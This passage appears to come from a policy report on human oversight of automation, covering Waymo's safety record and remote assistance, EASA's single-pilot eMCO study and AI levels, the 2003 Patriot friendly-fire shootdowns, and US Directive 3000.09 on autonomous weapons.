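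Most of the doubt concerns the human crash rate used for comparison. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human rate also varies greatly between cities. It is much higher in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, so Waymo's injury rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, even though Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.86).

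The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a lower standard than a sober professional in a new vehicle. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed part of this objection by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent human-driven models with modern safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. The company took part in that study too, so independent replication is desirable. Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports so that outside researchers can check them.

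Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The comparison omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its driving contributed, because police data have no equivalent. Waymo also needs a police report to count a crash as serious, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time for publication. Neither omission looks large enough to explain the difference. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers would on the same streets.

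The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required, but their figure assumed no deaths. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, although other road users set off both crashes. With two deaths over that mileage, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly double the human rate in the RAND calculation. The true rate may well be lower, but showing by this method that it is below the human rate would take a total of about 580 million miles with no further deaths.

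Waymo's cars have a good safety record on average, but they have had specific faults. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such violations that school year, several of them after Waymo had updated the software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had opened an investigation into the school bus violations in October 2025. It opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

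The school bus violations caused no injuries, so they do not appear in the crash comparison. A regulator has to look for such behaviour separately, because a fleet can break an important rule many times before anyone is hurt. California can immediately suspend vehicles whose driving software is under an open recall. This power is less useful when a company fixes the software before filing the recall, as Waymo did with the school buses.

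### When the driver's seat is empty

Waymo's record reflects the performance of both the cars and the people who help them remotely. The California DMV distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time, and remote assistants, who give the car information or a new goal. For example, a remote assistant might confirm that a lane is closed, and the car would then find its own way around. Remote drivers need a state permit and a good driving record, while remote assistants need a driver's licence and training for each kind of request they handle.

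The safety case must describe when the car requests help, what the assistant can see, how long responses take and how much delay the connection adds. The company must also explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty. But the rules don't limit the number of cars per assistant, set a deadline for responding to a car, or require a test of how often assistants give the wrong answer.

In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. A company could measure how often its assistants make such errors with a seeded-error test built from recorded scenes. The test would not cover cases in which the car is wrong but does not request help, such as when the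 Cruise car began to pull over without waiting for advice.

Requests for help can also arrive all at once. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars. Suppose, using invented rates, that each car needs 30 seconds of help an hour. The requests will keep 25 assistants busy and leave about 45 free. If a power cut then makes 1,000 of the cars need that much help every five minutes, the fleet will need about 117 assistants, and the queue will grow until cars are standing in the road. Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a blackout put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what they should do, and many of them blocked junctions while they waited. Testing cars one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Companies testing without drivers must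 now report monthly on cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, including whether several did so together and whether they blocked emergency vehicles.

Police officers and firefighters used to be able to speak to a driver or wave a car on. Since 1 July 2026, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* confirms, companies running driverless cars have had to provide substitutes:

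- a dedicated telephone line that staff who know the car's situation answer within 30 seconds
- a two-way voice link at the car, with the same time limit
- remote staff who can immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it
- an instruction to the whole fleet, within two minutes of an official's message, to leave or avoid an emergency area

Companies must also offer training to emergency crews and annually review their plans for dealing with those crews. These conditions are more precise than any the rules set for remote assistants' judgment. But companies certify that they meet them, and a certificate does not show how well the telephone line works during a blackout. The DMV could test the line with unannounced calls at busy times.

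Emergency services have no vote at any stage of approval, but they can now add to the evidence. Police may issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Before the utilities commission voted to expand the service in 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 incidents of driverless cars interfering with its work. Such interference has continued, and on 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of it, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

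California responded with Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. From July 2028, companies will need local technicians who can go to stranded cars, and will have to notify local governments of system-wide failures. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that local authorities will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. An ambulance crew has only a few minutes to treat a patient in cardiac arrest, so most dangerous delays would be too short to incur a fine.

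## The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

For most of a long flight, an autopilot steers the airliner while two pilots monitor it. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested, often asleep. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

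Airlines now put extra pilots on very long flights so that two can stay at the controls while the others sleep. Under eMCO, two pilots could cover some of these flights without the extra pilots. Single-pilot operations are a different proposal, which EASA describes as a possible later stage. One pilot would fly the whole way, with no second pilot on board.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance allows a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in cruise, after which the rested pilot needs another 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking the controls. An eMCO segment would be much longer, at 150 minutes in the version researchers tested for EASA.

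### What the second pilot does

The crew could begin a segment only if the autopilot was engaged, the aircraft had no serious faults and no bad weather was expected. They would first review the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and the emergency procedures. If a problem was more than one person could handle, the pilot flying would end the segment and wake the other.

| Task | Two pilots at the controls | One pilot resting |
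|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a pilot is ill or asleep | The other pilot notices | Sensors, a device that the pilot must respond to, or visits from cabin crew |
| Checking decisions and settings | The other pilot checks them | The pilot rechecks them alone, and software checks some predictable tasks |
| Dealing with a system failure | The pilots share the work | The pilot follows steps that the aircraft displays |
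| Descending after a loss of cabin pressure | The pilots put on masks and descend | The aircraft starts the descent while the pilot puts on a mask |
| Flying after a pilot collapses | The other pilot takes over | The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable until the resting pilot can take over |

As long as the pilot at the controls is well, the machine takes over few decisions. The pilot still decides whether to go around a storm or divert to another airport, but no longer has a colleague there to question a bad choice. If the pilot collapses, the autopilot flies with nobody in charge until the other pilot is alerted, wakes up and recovers from sleep. The aircraft therefore also has to be able to fly safely during that time without a pilot in control.

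### The equivalent-safety test

EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) lists the situations that crews have to handle, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and examines what would change in each if one pilot were resting. The study drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one on fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator and one on normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator.

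Pilots flying alone had few difficulties during uneventful cruise. They rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and the planned return to a two-pilot crew went smoothly. Problems appeared when the pilot became unwell or tired, or when something else went wrong.

Medical checks fail to predict more than half of pilot incapacitations. In an earlier study that simulated subtle incapacitation, a fellow pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cameras that track the eyes may fail in poor light or when a pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept more intrusive sensors. Software could check for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for long periods. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, though cargo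 flights may have no cabin crew. Even if the crew recognised the problem immediately, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a second pilot.

Fatigue is a more common problem. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported being bored throughout. A sleepy pilot alone at the controls has no colleague alongside to talk to, and has to recognise the problem and wake somebody.

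The pilot who wakes up may not be much help at first. Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The test procedure barred the resting pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants in the failure experiments found this rule hard to follow. Several called a fixed waiting period artificial, and it seemed especially unrealistic when the captain had to wait. Letting pilots judge their own readiness is also risky, because people who have just woken up tend to overestimate it.

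The A320 experiment did not find that sleep inertia made crews worse at handling an engine fire. But it had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so it is weak evidence about a pilot woken by the emergency itself. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder still to handle. At 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask before becoming unable to act usefully.

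The experiments also included a case in which cross-checking corrected a mistake. A pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin made an error of judgement in choosing an airport to divert to. The error was not corrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but more reliable flight controls would not have prevented this error.

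Even toilet breaks are a safety problem. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, which is less than the length of the segment. The pilot flying has to stay strapped in, so an urgent need to go could leave that pilot unable to fly while the other was still half asleep.

The final report concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA stated the same conclusion, but added that it was based on the current cockpit design and applied within the limits of the research.

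This finding is weaker than a finding that eMCO is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, including those for monitoring pilots and for briefing a pilot who has just woken up, so the researchers could not estimate how well these systems would work. The report also did not compare accident rates or set a numerical margin for "equivalent". In Europe, the missing evidence counted against the applicants and the two-pilot rule stayed in place, whereas the Utah pilot program went ahead even though neither the medical board nor Doctronic had an error rate for physicians' renewals.

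Supporters of eMCO could object to how the researchers applied the test. EASA asks for an equivalent *overall* level of safety, which would allow a gain in one part of a flight to make up for a loss in another. Two pilots who have slept during cruise might land more safely than two who have not. The researchers identified situations in which they could not show equivalent safety, but did not add up gains and losses over a whole flight. They also could not say whether pilots would be better rested. A manufacturer with good data on whole-flight safety and pilot rest would have a stronger case than the one the study assessed.

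### Is reliable automation enough?

Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article on single-pilot cockpits, sets out the historical argument for smaller crews. In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit might hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Technology has since replaced the last three, and very little happens in cruise, so supporters consider one pilot the logical next step. But the earlier reductions left two pilots who could check each other, and moving to one pilot would remove that check for hours at a time.

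A simple model shows why the reliability of the automation does not settle the matter. Suppose that over some number of flight hours the machine causes *m* dangerous errors, the pilot flying makes *h*, and a second pilot catches a fraction *c* of the pilot's errors. The number of errors left uncorrected is

*m* + *h*(1 − *c*)

With invented values of *m* = 1 error by the automation, *h* = 10 errors by the pilot and *c* = 80% of the pilot's errors caught by the second pilot, three errors remain. If the second pilot leaves and nothing takes over the checking, 11 remain. Making the automation perfect reduces the total only to ten, because the rest are the pilot's errors. To get back to three, the automation would also have to catch 70% of those.

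The pilot's own error rate may also change, since a lone pilot would have to watch quiet displays for up to five times the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. Other effects could favor a single pilot. Good software might prevent mistakes, and a second pilot sometimes agrees with a bad decision, which lowers *c*. These quantities have to be measured with real crews, not by testing the autopilot alone.

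IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The first claim fits the evidence well. The second goes further than the study, which found that cross-checking currently has no adequate substitute but did not rule out a future one.

### Manufacturers, unions and regulators

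Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of eMCO on large aircraft, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus said new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better during cruise. Forbes BiH, citing Reuters, reports that Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a project to introduce smaller long-haul crews by 2025. Supporters hope to save on salaries and training and to ease a shortage of pilots.

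The savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit because they assumed that the legal limits on pilots' flying time would stay the same. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training. If EASA relaxed the limits, airlines could save money, but the same two pilots would work longer days, and fatigue was already one of the main concerns in the study.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, IFALPA called the study "not a final verdict", but a reminder that safety must not give way to commercial convenience. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots across Europe, considered the idea stalled for now, according to the aviation site FLYER. In an earlier position paper, the ECA had asked for experts from outside EASA, including airline pilots, to help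 identify the risks. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but some of the unions' objections have independent support. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), writing on aviation medicine, also judged that sensors for detecting pilot incapacitation were unavailable or too unreliable. They added that data from today's long-haul flights cannot be used to predict how boredom, or sleep in short segments, would affect pilots under eMCO.

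EASA had become more cautious before the study ended. In January 2025, it moved its target for a decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, EASA said its rulemaking would focus on advanced cockpit technology for crews of two. A "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness might later support new kinds of operation, but only after its safety benefit has been proven in normal two-pilot flying.

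This order is sensible because a second pilot can correct the new equipment's errors while EASA learns how well it works. However, ordinary flights will provide evidence about false alarms much sooner than about real incapacitations. The final report puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, without specifying a period. If that is per flight hour, a fleet would have to fly about 100 million hours with pilots of that age to produce 100 cases for testing a monitor. A monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 hours would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real incapacitation, and under eMCO each could wake the resting pilot.

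To measure how many collapses a monitor detects, researchers would need pilots to simulate them, as in a seeded-error test. Drowsiness is common enough to study on regular flights. But even years of good data from two-pilot flights would leave part of the original question open, because a pilot with a colleague in the next seat is not bored and alone. Answering that part would require long simulator sessions, including at night, with one pilot alone.

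Regulators can also withdraw permission for one pilot to fly alone. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration announced that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two, and would cancel existing exemptions. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of other Citation models that also flew with one pilot. The comparison is between aircraft types, so it doesn't show how much a second pilot would have helped. The agency had also found incomplete training records and falsified checks, so it could no longer trust that pilots had received the special training the exemptions depended on.

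### EASA's levels for aviation AI

EASA is separately preparing rules for AI in aviation, including software that learns from data instead of following programmers' rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) sets out four levels, numbered 0 to 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest guidance, describes their subdivisions and the kinds of oversight expected. The table combines both sources.

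| Level | What the AI does | Human role | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Nobody works with it directly | Assess safety, security and ethics, as at every level |
| 1: assistance | Supports what a person perceives (1A) or decides (1B) | Makes every decision | Explain outputs in a form the user can act on |
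| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides and acts, either to help with the user's task (2A) or towards a shared goal (2B) | Oversees the AI and can override it at any time | Support communication and a shared view of the situation |
| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted (3A) or has no part (3B) | Provide remote oversight, or an independent system that does the overseer's job |

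The AI takes over decisions at Level 2, subject to a human veto, and at Level 3 the veto becomes remote or disappears. Developers' duties depend on the level and on how much damage a failure could do. They have to define the limits of the conditions in which the system will work and show that their training data represent those conditions. EASA's 2024 edition of the guidance has separate sections on explaining outputs to users, dividing work between people and AI, and managing errors and failures.

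In its conference paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. That question would be a good start for assessing oversight maturity, although the paper gives no minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

None of these duties was binding by September 2026. EASA had published its first formal proposal, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation. Level 3 is further behind. EASA published draft guidance on it in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August.

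An AI level describes how one AI system shares work with its user, while the equivalent-safety test compares a whole crew and aircraft with current practice. An aircraft that uses only conventional, rule-based automation has no AI level, but it could still fail the test because nobody would notice if the pilot fell ill.

The level can also stay the same when the danger changes. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit program by the company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would fit Level 1. In a cockpit with two pilots, the program gives the crew a third assessment of where to divert. With one pilot resting, it could be the only check on the other's choice but would still be at Level 1. EASA's draft approach partly allows for this, because it calls for more evidence when people rely on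 an output that nobody has independently verified. But evidence about the program would still have to be combined with evidence about the pilot using it, who may be tired and has no colleague to ask.

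## Patriot missile crews and the rules for autonomous weapons

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot crews had to judge a computer's output with little outside help. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army had come to rely on the system's automatic mode and had cut the crews' training.

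### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky as a separate track. A computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. It uses the object's flight path and other characteristics, including its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. A friendly aircraft with faulty IFF equipment doesn't answer the signal, just as a missile doesn't.

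*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways a Patriot battery can go from classifying a target to launching a missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (level 5 on the ten-level scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). The operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thinks the main fault of automatic mode is that it is almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence the computer's decisions.

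Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more numerous and easier to confuse. Early studies, including Hawley's, indicated that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software could not reliably handle unusual situations. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

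That changed in the Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there were no shootdowns, and the army came away confident in the system. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect. He describes no test that crews had to pass before the army widened the computer's authority. The war had also provided evidence mainly about Scuds, which was little help in estimating how often the computer would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

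### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

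The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew very little about the airspace beyond what their own screen showed. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the weapon fired itself. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

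If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command blamed the IFF failure for the misidentification and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight groups of contributory factors.

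### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

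An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley does not say how much time there would have been to do so. He considered the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. He also doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft.

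The standby rule formally returned the batteries to level 5, since no missile could leave without a human order. But the order to prepare was also the order to fire. Prior review is worthless if the reviewer doesn't know that an action counts as approval. Separate commands for preparing and firing would have given the director the second look that commanders wanted.

### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
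|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world also fitted a descending aircraft | Interference created a track for a missile that did not exist |
| Training | Crews practised on generic threats, not on those in Iraq or on false alarms | The tactical director did not know, or forgot, what the order would do |
| Doctrine | Crews were to fire early and trust the system, and the rules let them fire in self-defence | Batteries stayed in automatic mode behind an improvised safeguard |
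| Communications | The crew lacked IFF codes and a view of the wider airspace | Headquarters and the batteries attached different consequences to the same order |

Better software would have fixed only the problem in the first row. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee that later rejected levels of autonomy, also found failures throughout US air defence. Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The Board also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably combine their information about the same target.

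The Board's figures help to explain why a system that rarely made mistakes was still dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during 30 days of war, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. Suppose that a fraction *f* of friendly sorties ends in a mistaken launch and that the batteries fire at all nine missiles. The share of engagements directed at friendly aircraft is then

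41,000*f*/(41,000*f* + 9)

Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,500, which would look excellent in a test report, but two of the 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. Keeping mistakes to 1% of engagements would require a rate below about one in 450,000 sorties. By the rule of three, confirming that rate in advance would take about 1.35 million friendly sorties without a mistaken launch. The army could not have run such a trial, so it needed crews and procedures that would stop some errors.

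### Hawley's case against nominal control

US policy had long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A crew that doesn't know how the computer classifies tracks, or what is currently flying nearby, will approve whatever appears on the screen because they won't see any reason to overrule it.

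The Tornado case supports much of this. A crew who had practised with false alarms might have known that a descending aircraft with a failed IFF could look like a missile. But expertise could not have given them the airspace picture they lacked, and even an expert crew might have hesitated to risk their lives on the computer being wrong.

Hawley recommends three changes. Users should accept that the system is fallible and let their trust grow with experience of particular situations. Operators should train on difficult cases instead of what the army's own inquiry called "rote drills". Developers should test designs with users early, because formal tests usually come too late for major changes. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a related argument about acquisition and software development, and includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four accounts of military operations.

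The army acted on part of this advice. It accepted that the computer could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews how to query a classification. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and it kept rotating people out of the job before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported that, as of 2017, similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

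Hawley is an insider who had been warning about the automatic mode for years, and he does not publish crews' error rates before and after the changes. But his 1992 paper is unusually good evidence that the problem was foreseeable. He says such research can predict what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how many.

Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects, and says he is no longer sure what training would be adequate. The vigilance problem that Bainbridge described is severe for Patriot crews. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, summed up the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If no training can prepare people for that minute, the army has to limit when the automatic mode is on.

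### Too little time to deliberate

The case for firing automatically at ballistic missiles is strong. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition planners feared that missiles might carry chemical warheads, which could have made a delay catastrophic. Hawley agrees that operators who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed in a mass attack, and that too little trust in the automation is also dangerous.

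The Board concluded, however, that an operating style suited to heavy missile raids was a poor match for a month in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The need to react quickly could justify switching to automatic mode when a raid begins, but it is a weak reason to leave that mode on all day.

Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had misidentified the jet as one. In such cases, people have to exercise their judgement before the alarm, by deciding how narrow the classification criteria should be, which mode to use in each phase of the war, and where returning aircraft will fly. The British board wanted criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. Both measures would work however little time the crew had.

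In 2003, the Air Force's immediate response to the second shootdown was much blunter. It had operational control of Patriot units and barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because permission would often arrive too late to stop a ballistic missile. This demotion protected friendly aircraft and no more missiles came, but many people might have died if Iraq had kept firing.

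### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, sets the department's rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

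Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A weapon with both kinds of mode needs the same approvals. So does an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially. This list is broader than California's list of changes for driverless cars, which omits software updates.

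At the first review, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", limits engagements to the time and area the commander intended, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second review requires results, including the following.

| Required before use | What it tests | How it might have helped in 2003 |
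|---|---|---|
| Tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | The weapon | Exposed false tracks caused by interference |
| A demonstration that controls, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgement | The weapon and its crew together | Shown that readying a launcher could fire it |
| Training and doctrine that operators and commanders actually use, with periodic reviews | The people and the institution | Revealed that crews did not practise with false alarms |
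| Monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use | The institution | Flagged the use of automatic mode among thousands of friendly flights |
| Proof that the system can be reprogrammed quickly | The weapon and the institution | Let the army narrow the missile criteria for Iraq |

The armed services must also certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. This requirement offers limited protection, since the British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained".

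The joint demonstration in the second row comes closest to a test of oversight maturity, but it has no pass mark. The directive requires the research under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomy, but it sets no equivalent for the crew, such as the share of false tracks they must reject. The department could set a crew threshold using a seeded-error test in a simulator, mixing real attacks with phantom missiles and friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed. The score would also have to count real missiles that the crew let through.

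The rules also omit several things that Hawley considered essential, including a minimum time in the job. They specify no event, such as the loss of a friendly aircraft, that automatically returns a weapon to closer human control.

An automatic battery like Patriot that protects a base from missiles appears to be exempt from the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied installations, vehicles or ships against urgent or mass attacks, provided that the targets are equipment and not people. The reasoning is the same as in the argument about time. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and both crews in 2003 intended to hit a missile. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on testing, controls and training. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

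The directive also does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a rule covering everything from ship defences to drones, but each approval could state what the operators of that weapon must know and how much time they will have to decide. Hawley saw the consequences of leaving these requirements unspecified for "positive human control".

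Just Security also notes that the two categories can be hard to tell apart in use. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, the formation would count as a target group that a person selected. But if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them individually. If it may, the machine is making choices that the commander never reviewed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should cover software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

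### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. The deadline fell on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version, although the department may have replaced it without announcing it.

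AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the president's memo, which calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Obeying the chain of command would not have prevented either shootdown. The launcher that destroyed the F/A-18 fired after an order from headquarters, and the fault was that the order did more than the director intended. In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks.

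Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the existing review is. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the process and to which weapons. There is better evidence on staffing for related work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, but monitoring requires staff, and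 it is one of the few requirements in the directive that test the institution.

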